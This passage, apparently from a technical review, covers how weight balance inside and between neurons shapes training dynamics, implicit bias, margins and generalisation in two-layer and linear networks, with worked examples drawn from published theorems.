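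Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019 that a large random network contains a much smaller one that performs about as well when trained alone from its original starting weights. They called this smaller network a winning lottery ticket, and found examples by training the full network and removing the weights that were small at the end. In Pinson's account, the winning neurons are those that start near a useful direction. This would explain why researchers can often identify winning tickets early in training, and why the signs of the starting weights matter more than their exact values, since the signs largely determine a neuron's direction.

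Predicting early in training which neurons the network will need can fail. Groups of neurons learn at different speeds, so pruning at a fixed early step can delete a slow group that the network needs later. The target directions can also change once the loss falls, and a badly placed neuron may then become useful. Pinson did not retrain the best-aligned neurons on their own, which would have been the most direct test of whether they form a winning ticket. The account also concerns whole neurons, whereas Frankle and Carbin removed individual weights.

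### One neuron after another

As the starting weights are set closer to zero, neurons grow so unequally that they reach a visible size one at a time. The loss stays flat for a long time, drops suddenly when a neuron grows, then flattens again. On each plateau the weights are close to a saddle point, so this pattern is called saddle-to-saddle learning.

Town and colleagues proved that it happens in two-layer ReLU networks when the n training inputs are orthogonal and have length 1. Gradient flow trains both layers on the squared loss, and every neuron starts with |a| = ‖w‖ = α. Orthogonality simplifies the problem because wⱼ · xᵢ changes only in response to the error on example i. A neuron that starts inactive on an example therefore stays inactive on it.

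In the limit of small α, a short algorithm gives the whole course of training:

1. For each neuron that is still near zero, list the unfitted examples that activated it at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight. The neuron turns towards the sum of |yᵢ|xᵢ over its list.
2. Let R be the length of this sum, which equals the square root of Σyᵢ². The neuron's norm grows exponentially at the rate R/n.
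3. The first neuron to reach a norm of order 1 jumps to ‖w‖² = a² = R. It now fits every example on its list and stops changing.
4. Remove those examples from the other lists. The remaining neurons keep the size they have reached, turn to their new directions and continue from step 2.

Suppose there are four examples with labels 4, 3, 2 and 1, and three neurons with positive outgoing weights. The table gives times in units of log(1/α).

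| Neuron | Initial list | R at first | Norm at time 0.8 | R after time 0.8 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 5 | jumps | – | contributes 5 |
| B | 2, 3, 4 | 3.74 | α^0.25 | 2.24 | jumps at time 1.25, contributes 2.24 |
| C | 1, 4 | 4.12 | α^0.18 | 1 | stays near zero |

At time 0.8, neuron C is larger than B. But most of C's growth was driven by example 1, which A has just fitted, so B overtakes C and fits the last two examples. All three neurons started with the same norm and perfect within-neuron balance, yet C ends with almost no effect on the output.

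The network can fit all the data only if every example is on some neuron's list. A random neuron is active on a given example with probability ½, and its outgoing weight has the right sign with probability ½. The chance that the example is on none of m neurons' lists is therefore (3/4)^m, and the chance that this happens for any of n examples is at most n(3/4)^m. For this bound to be small, the width m has to exceed log n/log(4/3) by some margin. For 1,000 examples, 41 neurons are enough to bring it below 1%. The theorem also requires the neurons to have different lists, which is very likely if m is far below 2^(n/2) and both signs are common among the labels. Town and colleagues expect that neurons with identical lists would behave like a single neuron whose squared norm is the sum of theirs.

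For the final weights θ, they prove with high probability that

½‖θ‖² ≤ 5(√n₊ + √n₋) max|yᵢ|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. This requires log m to be of smaller order than n̄^(1/8)/log n̄, where n̄ is the smaller of n₊ and n₋. If every label is 1 or −1, the smallest value that fits the data is √n₊ + √n₋, so training ends within a factor of 5 of the minimum.

The proof relies on each new neuron fitting about half of the remaining examples whose labels match its sign. If n₊ labels are 1, successive neurons contribute about √(n₊/2), √(n₊/4), √(n₊/8) and so on. These contributions sum to about 2.4√n₊, and the ninth is only a sixteenth of the first.

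In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss fell at the times the algorithm predicted. The starting norms were e⁻⁵⁰⁰, so small that the program had to store their scale separately. In further runs with 32 examples and various widths, the squared norm of the trained network approached the minimum as the network widened if the weights started at scale 10⁻³⁰. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the squared norm increased with width.

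### Alternating Gradient Flows

*Alternating Gradient Flows*, by Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, had already proposed a similar algorithm for many kinds of two-layer networks. It divides neurons into dormant ones, whose weights are close to zero, and active ones. Each dormant neuron turns to increase its utility, which is the average product of its output and the error left by the active neurons. The algorithm adds up each dormant neuron's utility over time, and the first neuron whose total reaches a threshold becomes active. All the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which changes the errors and therefore the dormant neurons' utilities. Unlike the fitted neurons in the orthogonal case, active neurons can keep changing and may become dormant again.

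Norms become even more unequal in networks that multiply three sets of trainable weights, where a small neuron's effect on the loss scales as the cube of its norm (κ = 3) instead of the square. If two neurons with the same direction and pull start at norms 0.01 and 0.02, the smaller has grown only to 0.02 when the larger reaches 1. In a balanced ReLU network, it would have reached 0.5.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues applied the algorithm to a network with κ = 3 whose neurons square their input. The network learns addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap around after p − 1. In a test with p = 20 and 18 neurons, they encoded the numbers with a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order of strength, and its neurons divided into groups with one frequency each. Six neurons are enough to learn one frequency exactly. The analysis assumes that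 a whole group becomes active at once, although the algorithm activates one neuron at a time.

For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, they proved that the algorithm matches gradient flow started from vanishingly small weights. For fully connected linear networks, the match is a conjecture supported by simulations. Town and colleagues proved it for a ReLU network, but only with orthogonal data.

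### Deliberate imbalance

Changing the imbalance inside neurons can make their contributions either more or less equal. In *Get rich quick*, Kunin, Raventós and colleagues derive an equation for the contribution p = a‖w‖ of a ReLU neuron. For a neuron with a positive outgoing weight, imbalance δ and direction u, it is

dp/dt = √(δ² + 4p²)(u · G).

When δ = 0, a neuron grows at a rate proportional to p. When |δ| is much larger than p, the rate is close to |δ|(u · G) and hardly depends on p, so neurons with the same direction and the same large imbalance grow by equal amounts, as they do when the outgoing weights are fixed.

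The next table applies the equation to two aligned neurons whose contributions start at 0.0001 and 0.0004 and must add up to 1. With no imbalance, they are the two neurons from the start of this section.

| Size of each neuron's imbalance | Final contributions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 and 0.80 |
| 0.0001 | 0.21 and 0.79 |
| 0.001 | 0.37 and 0.63 |
| 0.01 | 0.485 and 0.515 |

An imbalance of size 0.01 can come from outgoing weights of about 0.1 and incoming norms of 0.001 and 0.004. So a small imbalance shared by both neurons is enough to make their contributions almost equal.

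Once the neurons share a direction, the sign of the imbalance makes no difference. But it affects whether they come to share one, because larger outgoing weights make neurons turn faster. If the outgoing weights start larger, a small movement of the weights can greatly change which examples activate each neuron. If the incoming weights start larger, training mostly changes how much each neuron contributes. When there are too few neurons to fit the data this way, they eventually turn, after a delay that grows with the imbalance.

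Linear networks lack the first of these behaviours because changing the direction of a linear neuron's input weights does not change which examples activate it. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as both the input and the output, a large imbalance makes training lazy, whether it is positive or negative, as long as it has the same sign in every neuron.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues also shrank the starting weights of the first layer in larger networks. In a convolutional network, this produced smoother image filters, with similar training and test accuracy. In a one-layer transformer learning modular arithmetic, they shrank only the embedding, which holds less than 6% of the parameters. The transformer then needed much less training to go from memorising its examples to solving new ones. These experiments concern which features a network learns and how fast, and do not address how evenly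 those features are spread across its neurons.

Neurons with larger imbalances grow faster. Suppose two aligned neurons both start with a contribution of 0.0001, one with an imbalance of size 0.01 and the other with none. When their contributions add up to 1, the first contributes 0.96 and the second 0.04.

Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, study this race in a linear network with two hidden neurons and one output. One neuron may finish learning before the other has visibly begun. The paper calls this outcome specialisation, meaning that one neuron carries a feature and the rest stay inactive, even if there is only one feature to learn. For neurons whose outgoing weights start larger than their incoming ones, it happens when the faster neuron's imbalance is sufficiently larger than the slower one's. Raising the slower neuron's imbalance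 counteracts the effect.

Earlier work by Goldt and colleagues suggested that networks with sigmoidal activations concentrate a feature in few neurons, while ReLU networks spread it out. Jarvis and colleagues found that both kinds of network can do both, depending on their starting weights. When two student neurons learned one teacher neuron, the strongest influence on the outcome was how unequal the students' outgoing weights were at the start.

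An unequal division can be useful if the network later has to learn a second task. Elastic weight consolidation protects old knowledge by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the first task. When only one student had learned the first teacher, a suitable penalty kept that student fixed and left the other free to learn the second teacher. When both had learned it, all their weights seemed equally important, so a strong penalty blocked new learning and a weak one let the network forget the old task.

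### Why the XOR problem evens out features

Training both layers can still make different features equally strong. Glasgow (2024) proved a result of this kind in *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks*. The inputs have d coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the label is −x₁x₂, a version of "exclusive or" (XOR). The first two coordinates divide the inputs into four groups, and a ReLU network can learn the function with neurons in four directions, one per group. The paper shows that ordinary minibatch SGD on the logistic loss brings the error close to zero with about d examples, up to a power of log d.

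While the network is small, its neurons evolve independently, and only a small fraction find a useful direction. These neurons come to dominate the network because their outgoing weights grow along with their incoming ones. This first phase makes the neurons more unequal. In a second phase, SGD evens out the strengths of the four features.

This happens because each feature has its own inputs, and so its own errors. In an idealised version, let c be the combined output of the neurons for one group of inputs, counted as positive when it has the correct sign. The slope of the logistic loss has size 1/(1 + e^c), so balanced neurons give

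dc/dt = kc/(1 + e^c),

with the same constant k for every group. The stronger feature initially gains more, but its relative growth slows sooner because its errors shrink first. If two features start at 0.01 and 0.1, the weaker is at 0.17 when the stronger reaches 1, and at 4.83 when the stronger reaches 5.

Neurons that serve the same feature have the same errors, so no such correction acts between them, and their norms can stay unequal even as the four features become equally strong.

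## Which solution the network reaches: norms, sparsity and margins

The imbalance inside neurons can determine which function a network learns, as well as how its weights express that function. The clearest case is the diagonal linear network, which has one neuron per input coordinate and no activation function. Its output is Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ with wᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, where uᵢ and vᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. If there are fewer training examples than coordinates, infinitely many vectors w can fit all the examples.

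Suppose gradient flow starts from w = 0 with the same imbalance in every neuron. If the imbalance is large, training ends close to the fit with the smallest Euclidean (ℓ2) norm. As the imbalance shrinks towards zero, the end point approaches the fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Fits with a small ℓ1 norm tend to be sparse, meaning most of their entries are zero.

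### From the imbalance to the norm

Let gᵢ be minus the derivative of the loss with respect to wᵢ. Under gradient flow, wᵢ changes at the rate (uᵢ² + vᵢ²)gᵢ. Because the imbalance D = uᵢ² − vᵢ² stays constant, this gives the same kind of equation as for the contribution of a ReLU neuron in the previous section:

dwᵢ/dt = √(D² + 4wᵢ²) gᵢ.

When the imbalance is large, the coordinates move as in ordinary linear regression, except that their speed differs by a constant factor. When it is small, coordinates that are already large grow faster than small ones.

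To find the end point, take D to be positive and divide both sides by the square root. The left side becomes the time derivative of ½ arcsinh(2wᵢ/D), where arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine. For the squared loss, gᵢ is a sum over the training examples of the remaining error times coordinate i of the input. Integrating from w = 0 gives

½ arcsinh(2wᵢ/D) = Σₙ cₙxₙᵢ,

where xₙᵢ is coordinate i of example n and cₙ is the error on that example, added up over the whole of training. This is the first-order condition for minimising

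Q(w) = Σᵢ ∫₀^(wᵢ) ½ arcsinh(2z/D) dz

among all w that fit the data. Q is strictly convex, so only one fit satisfies the condition. Min and colleagues give a general version of this argument, called implicit mirror flow. It works whenever the matrix that multiplies the gradient is the inverse of the Hessian of some convex function.

When D is large, arcsinh(2z/D) is close to 2z/D, so Q is close to Σwᵢ²/(2D) and minimising it minimises the Euclidean norm. When D is very small, arcsinh(2z/D) grows only logarithmically in z, so Q is close to ½ log(1/D) Σ|wᵢ| and minimising it minimises the ℓ1 norm.

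Suppose the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 2. The network fits it when w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The second coordinate of the input is twice the first, so arcsinh(2w₂/D) = 2 arcsinh(2w₁/D), which simplifies to w₂ = 2w₁√(1 + 4w₁²/D²). Solving this together with w₁ + 2w₂ = 2 gives the end point for each imbalance.

| Imbalance D of both neurons | w₁ | w₂ | Euclidean norm | ℓ1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
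| very large | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.894 | 1.200 |
| 1 | 0.342 | 0.829 | 0.897 | 1.171 |
| 0.1 | 0.148 | 0.926 | 0.938 | 1.074 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.975 | 0.977 | 1.025 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 1.002 |
| towards zero | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All these networks fit the example exactly, but their outputs on the new input (1, 0) range from 0.4 to 0. The imbalance therefore determines which function the network learns. The weights must not all start at zero, because u = v = 0 is a saddle point that gradient flow never leaves.

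If the neurons have different imbalances, training can end at a fit where neither norm is small. With D = 1 for the first neuron and 0.01 for the second, the first moves much sooner and the end point is about (1.75, 0.13). As both imbalances shrink in proportion, this head start loses its effect and the end point still approaches (0, 1).

That changes in deeper diagonal networks. Min and colleagues describe a result by Yun and colleagues for networks with L layers, where the last layer starts at zero and the others start at εaᵢ in coordinate i. As ε goes to zero, training minimises Σ|wᵢ|/|aᵢ|^(L−2). In the example above, a three-layer network would reach (2, 0) instead of (0, 1) if a₁ were more than twice a₂.

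### Scale and shape of the starting weights

Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of balance and overall size in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*. Their diagonal network has two neurons per coordinate, with wᵢ = u₊v₊ − u₋v₋. Both neurons start with the same weights, u₀ and v₀, so the initial output is zero whatever the size of those weights. The end point minimises the same function Q, with 2(u₀² + v₀²) in place of D.

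For a fixed product u₀v₀, the quantity 2(u₀² + v₀²) is smallest when the two weights are equal. With a product of 0.0001, a balanced start at u₀ = v₀ = 0.01 leads to (0.010, 0.995) in the example, whereas u₀ = 1 and v₀ = 0.0001 lead to (0.379, 0.811). However, a balanced start does not guarantee a sparse solution. With u₀ = v₀ = 10, every neuron has zero imbalance, but 2(u₀² + v₀²) is 400 and training ends close to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm.

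Azulay and colleagues tested this on regression problems with 100 noisy examples and 1,000 coordinates, of which only five affected the label. Test error was low for small balanced starts and rose as the starting weights became more unbalanced, even when their product was very small. The sparse target favours this result because the number of examples needed by the smallest-ℓ1 fit grows only with the logarithm of the number of coordinates, whereas the number needed by the smallest-ℓ2 fit is proportional to the number of coordinates.

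In a fully connected linear network, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ(wⱼ · x), small starting weights lead to a different solution. Each gradient for wⱼ is a linear combination of the training inputs, so if the incoming weights start close to zero and the outgoing weights stay bounded, the final linear function is almost such a combination too. The only exact fit of that form is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Azulay and colleagues prove that training reaches this fit in the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero. In the example, such a network learns (0.4, 0.8) from any tiny start, balanced or not, so the imbalance affects only how the weights represent the function.

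For larger starting weights, balance can affect the function here as well. The mirror-flow argument fails because the required convex function does not exist, but Azulay and colleagues found a way round this for a single hidden neuron. They multiply the equation of motion by a positive factor, which changes the speed of training without changing its path, and for a suitable factor a convex function exists. If the neuron starts balanced with a linear function β₀, training minimises

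‖β‖^(3/2) − (3/2)‖β₀‖^(−1/2) β₀ · β

among all linear functions β that fit the data. An extremely unbalanced neuron with the larger weight on the outgoing side ends at the fit closest to β₀ instead.

### ReLU regression: no exact rule beyond balance

Even for a single ReLU neuron, there is no useful function like Q. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, study a neuron with output ReLU(w · x), trained by gradient flow from w = 0. They prove that if training always ends at an exact fit that minimises some function R(w), then R must take the same value at every nonzero w, so it cannot predict where training ends.

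The proof uses three examples with inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ) and labels 16, 18 and 0. For any γ ≥ 0, the neuron fits them exactly when its weights are (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0. At the start of training, the second weight rises above zero, which activates the third example if γ is positive. Its label is 0, so its gradient pushes the third weight down. Later the second weight falls, the third example becomes inactive, and the third weight stops changing.

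The final value of s is 0 for γ = 0, about −0.04 for γ = 1 and about −0.21 for γ = 5. All of these points fit the data for every γ, so R must be equal at all of them. Rotating and rescaling the inputs and labels extends this equality to all nonzero weight vectors. The argument does not apply to leaky ReLU, for which training ends at the exact fit nearest the start.

If training from zero reaches an exact fit, the norm of the weights is at most twice the smallest possible for an exact fit. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, which implies that gradient flow never moves the weights further from any exact fit w*. The weights start at distance ‖w*‖ from w*, so they end within ‖w*‖ of w* and therefore within 2‖w*‖ of zero.

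Vardi and Shamir then train an outgoing weight as well, starting it close to zero. Gradient flow now ends at balanced weights, so R can take different values at balanced and unbalanced weights, but it must be constant among the nonzero balanced ones. This result relies on an assumption about the limit of small initial weights, which they checked by simulation. Balanced weights can represent every function that a single hidden neuron can compute, so knowing that the weights are balanced does not narrow down which function the network learns. The result does not exclude rules that depend on the training data, or approximate rules like the factor of two.

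### Lowest rank can differ from smallest norm

Even with many neurons, small initial weights can lead to a simple solution. *Learning a Neuron by a Shallow ReLU Network* (Chistikov, Englert and Lazić, 2023) considers a teacher with one ReLU neuron v* of norm 1, where all training inputs lie within 45° of v*. Both layers of the student are trained, and every neuron starts balanced. Neurons with positive outgoing weights that are active on at least one example gather around one direction, then grow and turn together until they match the teacher. Neurons with negative outgoing weights become inactive on all examples.

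For a fixed starting size, the students generally keep small angles between them. As that size goes to zero, the trained network approaches one in which every nonzero neuron points along v*, so the matrix of incoming weights has rank 1, the lowest possible. The theorem does not determine how the neurons divide the norm, so some can still be much larger than others.

Chistikov and colleagues show that this network need not also have the smallest norm. In one example, v* = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and the three training inputs are (10, 1, 20), (−9, 1, 20) and (0, 0, 1), with labels 16.6, 16.6 and 0.8. Three balanced neurons can also fit these labels. The table gives each neuron's direction and its product a‖w‖, which for a balanced neuron is half its total squared norm.

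| Direction of the neuron | a‖w‖ | Outputs on the three inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.800 | 16, 16, 0.8 |
| along (10, 1, 0) | 0.060 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| along (−9, 1, 0) | 0.066 | 0, 0.6, 0 |

The products sum to 0.926, compared with 1 for a network whose neurons all point along v*. The alternative has a smaller norm because ReLU sets the negative responses of its last two neurons to zero. Both networks can be balanced within each neuron, but they are different functions, so balance does not determine which one training reaches. Training from a small initialisation leads to the one with the larger norm.

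Chistikov and colleagues prove that the lowest-rank networks are also the smallest-norm ones for some datasets but not for others, depending on the angles between the teacher and certain vectors computed from the inputs. When the inputs are orthogonal, low rank and small norm do not conflict among examples whose labels have the same sign. Town and colleagues bounded the final norm in this orthogonal case within a factor of five of the minimum.

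### Nearly orthogonal inputs

Random inputs with many more dimensions than examples are nearly orthogonal, which makes the end point of training easier to predict. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one ReLU neuron with its outgoing weight fixed at 1, or a pair with outgoing weights fixed at 1 and −1. Because the outgoing weights are fixed, the imbalance is not conserved. The incoming weights start small, with each neuron slightly active on every example.

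After one gradient step, the positive neuron is inactive on all examples with negative labels and active on all those with positive labels. With high probability it stays that way, so the rest of its training is linear regression on the positive examples. The negative neuron does the same with the signs reversed.

Each neuron ends near its counterpart in the smallest-norm solution, but does not match it if labels of both signs occur. When both signs are common, the distance between the two is of order √(n/d) for n examples in d dimensions with unit variance in every direction. This distance shrinks as d grows, but that solution's norm is of the same order and shrinks too, so the relative difference need not shrink.

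Two orthogonal inputs of length √d, with labels 1 and −1, show why. Suppose the positive neuron starts close to zero and takes steps of size 1/(2d). After the first step, its response to the negative example is about −0.5. The neuron is then inactive on that example, so no later step corrects the response. The smallest-norm neuron would have a response of exactly 0 to the same example. The distance between the trained neuron and the smallest-norm neuron is 0.5/√d, and the smallest norm is 1/√d, so the relative difference is 50% for every d. A step fifty times smaller would reduce it to 1%, but the theorem requires steps of order 1/d.

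The exact result also depends on the special start. With a random start, a single neuron can be inactive on a positive example and never learn it. Lai and colleagues extend the theorem to more neurons, but only when different neurons start active on different examples.

### Margins in classification

In classification with the exponential or logistic loss, the weights have no finite end point once the network classifies every example correctly, because larger weights reduce the loss further. The useful question is then which direction the weight vector θ approaches as its norm grows. For networks in which multiplying all weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c, such as ReLU networks without biases, Lyu and Li (2020) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) largely answered it. Their results require gradient flow to reach a loss low enough that every example is on the correct side. The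 loss then goes to zero, and the direction of θ converges to that of a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point of the problem

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example,

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1. Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the margin. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for a solution:

θ = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇f(θ; xᵢ), with λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 if yᵢf(θ; xᵢ) > 1.

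These conditions force within-neuron balance. For a ReLU neuron, w · ∂f/∂w and a · ∂f/∂a both equal the neuron's contribution to the output. Taking the inner product of each side of the KKT equation with the neuron's own weights therefore gives

‖w‖² = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ a ReLU(w · xᵢ) = a².

The conservation law leads to the same conclusion, because a fixed imbalance becomes negligible relative to the norm as the norm grows indefinitely. Every possible limit is therefore balanced, however unbalanced the initial weights were, so we cannot use balance to distinguish good limits from bad ones.

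Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, examined whether these KKT points maximise the margin, and proved that they do for fully connected linear networks of any depth. The proof uses the conservation laws to show that, in the limit, each weight matrix has rank 1, all the matrices have the same norm, and neighbouring matrices align. Ji and Telgarsky had already shown that the resulting linear function has the largest possible margin. Because the norms are equal, no other set of weights expresses this function with a smaller total norm. Balance here affects only how the weights express the function.

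A ReLU network with two hidden neurons can reach a solution with a much larger norm than necessary. This happens, for example, with inputs (1, ¼) and (−1, ¼), both with label 1, when the first neuron starts active on both inputs with a positive outgoing weight and the second starts inactive on both. The second neuron never moves, so the first must fit both examples alone. It converges to incoming weights w = (0, 2) and outgoing weight a = 2, which gives ½‖θ‖² = 4. If each neuron fitted one example, ½‖θ‖² could be 1.94.

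The limit is perfectly balanced but not even a local optimum. Tilting the first neuron even slightly towards one input, and having the second neuron make up the lost output on the other input, lowers the norm. Vardi and colleagues can make the ratio between the two norms as large as they like by moving the inputs closer to opposite directions. About 0.6% of starts meet the conditions if the neurons' starting directions are uniformly random and their outgoing weights are equally likely to be positive or negative.

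Diagonal linear networks can fail too. With the single input (1, 2) and label 1, if training starts at u = v = (1, 0), the second coordinate stays at zero throughout. The limit w = (1, 0) has ½‖θ‖² = 1, whereas w = (0, ½) can be reached with ½‖θ‖² = ½. This failure requires a weight pair that starts at exactly zero. For linear networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, Vardi and colleagues prove that the limit is a global optimum if no neuron's incoming weights are all zero at the limit.

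That condition is not sufficient for deeper diagonal networks. With three layers, input (1, 1) and all weights starting at 1, symmetry keeps the two coordinates equal, so the limit has ½‖θ‖² = 1.89, whereas using one coordinate alone would give 1.5. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no shared weights, the limit is a local optimum, though not necessarily a global one, if every neuron has a nonzero total input on every example.

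### How long the margin limit takes

The starting imbalance can affect the function at any loss that training reaches in practice, even when it does not affect the limit. An example is the earlier diagonal network with input (1, 2) and label 1, this time with both neurons starting at w = 0 with the same positive imbalance D. The relation w₂ = 2w₁√(1 + 4w₁²/D²) still holds, and both weights now grow without limit, so w₂/w₁ goes to infinity for every D and the direction of w approaches (0, 1).

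With D = 1, however, w₂ reaches 100 times w₁ only when w₁ is about 25 and w₂ about 2,500. The exponential loss is then about 10⁻²¹⁸², far below anything a computer could reach. With D = 0.01, the weights reach the same ratio at a loss of about 10⁻²². Azulay and colleagues cite Moroshko and colleagues, who also showed that, even on toy problems, the loss must be unrealistically small to reach the margin limit.

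### Networks with skip connections

Many modern networks do not satisfy the scaling condition, because they have skip connections or non-homogeneous activations. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to networks that satisfy the condition approximately. The deviation from exact scaling must grow more slowly with the weights than the output does, and training must first reach a loss that is small compared with this deviation. The margin then rises almost steadily and the direction of the weights converges.

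Cai and colleagues' proof that the limit is a KKT point also requires the output to have continuous derivatives with respect to the weights, which excludes ReLU. The margin problem in this case uses only the part of the network that dominates when the weights are large. For the linear residual network f(x) = c · (x + VWx), this part is c · VWx, without the skip connection.

The KKT conditions then force c, V and W to have equal norms in the limit. Gradient flow does not conserve the difference between ‖c‖² and ‖V‖², because the skip connection contributes to the gradient for c but not the gradient for V. Training therefore creates this layer balance instead of preserving it. But here too, every possible KKT limit has equal norms, so they do not determine which function the network learns.

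## Does balance help networks generalise?

An argument that balance improves generalisation needs four premises:

1. Training produces balanced weights.
2. Balanced weights have a small norm or low sharpness.
3. Networks with a small norm or low sharpness compute simple functions.
4. Simple functions predict new examples well.

The first premise holds only under certain conditions, such as small starting weights and, for balance between neurons, fixed outgoing weights. The other three premises have exceptions even when training produces balance.

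### Balance, norm and sharpness

Balancing a neuron gives it the smallest norm that rescaling can achieve without changing the network's function. That norm can still be large, because balanced weights can represent every function that the network can compute. If a ReLU network has memorised random labels, it will still have memorised them after we rescale its neurons to balance them all. Balance therefore does not guarantee a simple function, which needs a norm that is small compared with other fits to the same data.

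Balance does not always minimise sharpness either, although it does for a single ReLU neuron that matches its target exactly and has independent Gaussian inputs of variance 1. If the neuron has incoming weights w with norm r and an outgoing weight a, the Hessian of the loss ½E[(f(x) − y)²] has one eigenvalue of (a² + r²)/2, one of zero, and one of a²/2 for each input direction perpendicular to w. The sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, (a² + r²)/2, which is lowest at a = r when the product ar is fixed.

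Suppose that one input perpendicular to w has a variance of 100 instead of 1. Its eigenvalue becomes 50a². If ar = 1, the balanced neuron has a sharpness of 50, whereas a neuron with a² = 0.1 and r² = 10 has a sharpness of 5.05. The unbalanced neuron is about ten times flatter, although its total squared norm is 10.1, compared with 2 for the balanced neuron.

The answer also depends on how we measure flatness. Some researchers use the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues instead of the largest one. With d inputs of variance 1, this sum is (da² + r²)/2, which is smallest when r² = da². Minibatch noise pushes a neuron with one output towards this same ratio.

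Balance between neurons sometimes has no effect on sharpness. If m student neurons with outgoing weights of 1 all point in the same direction as one teacher neuron and together match it exactly, the sharpness for inputs of variance 1 is m/2, no matter how the teacher's norm is split among them.

### The same predictions from unbalanced weights

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that the symmetries of a ReLU network let the same function be computed at arbitrarily sharp minima. This is an objection to any explanation of generalisation based on the geometry of the final weights. For example, take the neuron above with r = a = 1 and all inputs of variance 1. Multiplying its incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 raises the sharpness from 1 to about 5,000 and the imbalance from 0 to about 10,000. The predictions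 and the test error don't change.

It follows that neither the sharpness of a finished network nor its balance, within or between neurons, can cause its test error.

Flatness could still correlate with generalisation among the networks that training produces. But *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out that rescaling can change such a correlation arbitrarily, and that some of the measures proposed as a remedy still changed when single neurons were rescaled. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, review studies that found little correlation between sharpness and test error even with measures designed not to depend on scale, such as adaptive sharpness. In several cases, sharper minima generalised better. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural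 Networks under Gradient Descent*, also conclude from earlier work that flatness alone cannot characterise generalisation.

### Two replies

Balance still matters during training, because it can change which function gradient descent finds. In the diagonal linear network of the previous section, small balanced weights led to the sparse solution (0, 1), while a very large imbalance led to (0.4, 0.8).

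Whether the balanced or the unbalanced start predicts better depends on the target. If the true weights are (0, 1), the balanced start gives no error and the unbalanced one gives a mean squared error of 0.2 on standard Gaussian inputs. If the true weights are (0.4, 0.8), the errors swap. This example shows that balance can affect generalisation, but not that it usually helps.

Another reply is that balance makes norms comparable across networks. If every neuron is balanced, half the total squared norm equals Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖, which rescaling cannot change, so comparing the norms of two balanced networks avoids the objection. However, we can compute this sum for an unbalanced network too. Balance is then a convenience for measuring a network and does not improve its predictions. The sum also depends on more than the function the network computes, since two neurons whose outputs cancel still add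 to it.

### From a small margin norm to few linear regions

We can measure the simplicity of a network with a single input by counting its linear regions, the intervals on which its function is a straight line. Savarese and colleagues, and later Ergen and Pilanci, showed that joining neighbouring training points with straight lines gives a smallest-norm fit. This supports the idea that a small norm leads to a simple function, but other smallest-norm fits exist, and the results leave the biases out of the norm. Training may also fail to reach the smallest norm.

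In *On the Effective Number of Linear Regions in Shallow Univariate ReLU Networks*, Safran, Vardi and Lee (2022) avoid these gaps for classification. They consider labels of 1 and −1 that change sign at most r times along the line. If gradient flow on the logistic or exponential loss brings the loss below 1/n for n training examples, the weights converge in direction to a network with at most 32r + 67 linear regions, however wide the network is. The number of examples needed for a test error of ε grows like r log(1/ε)/ε, plus a term for the allowed failure probability, and does not depend on the width.

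The proof uses the fact that training approaches a KKT point of the margin problem. Neurons at such a point are always balanced, but we could also balance a network with any number of regions by rescaling it. The simplicity must therefore come from the other KKT conditions.

The theorem assumes extremely unbalanced initial weights in order to guarantee that training reaches a low enough loss. Suppose that 1,000 inputs are spread uniformly over the interval from −1 to 1, that the labels change sign twice, and that the shortest stretch with one label has length 0.5. For a failure probability of 10%, the conditions require about 84,000 neurons. At that width, the incoming weights need a standard deviation of at least 3 × 10¹³, and the outgoing weights need a standard deviation of at most about 5 × 10⁻²¹. The final network has at most 131 linear regions, although a network with 84,000 neurons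 could have about 84,000.

Safran and colleagues use large incoming weights to keep the kinks in the network's function almost in place until the network classifies every example correctly. Training effectively discards the redundant neurons only after that point. The result is good evidence that gradient flow can find simple functions in wide networks, but it does not show that balanced starting weights are responsible.

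### Neural collapse

A network's hidden responses can also be simple. One example is neural collapse, which researchers observe late in the training of classifiers. The last hidden layer responds almost identically to all training examples of a class, and the average responses to different classes move as far apart as possible.

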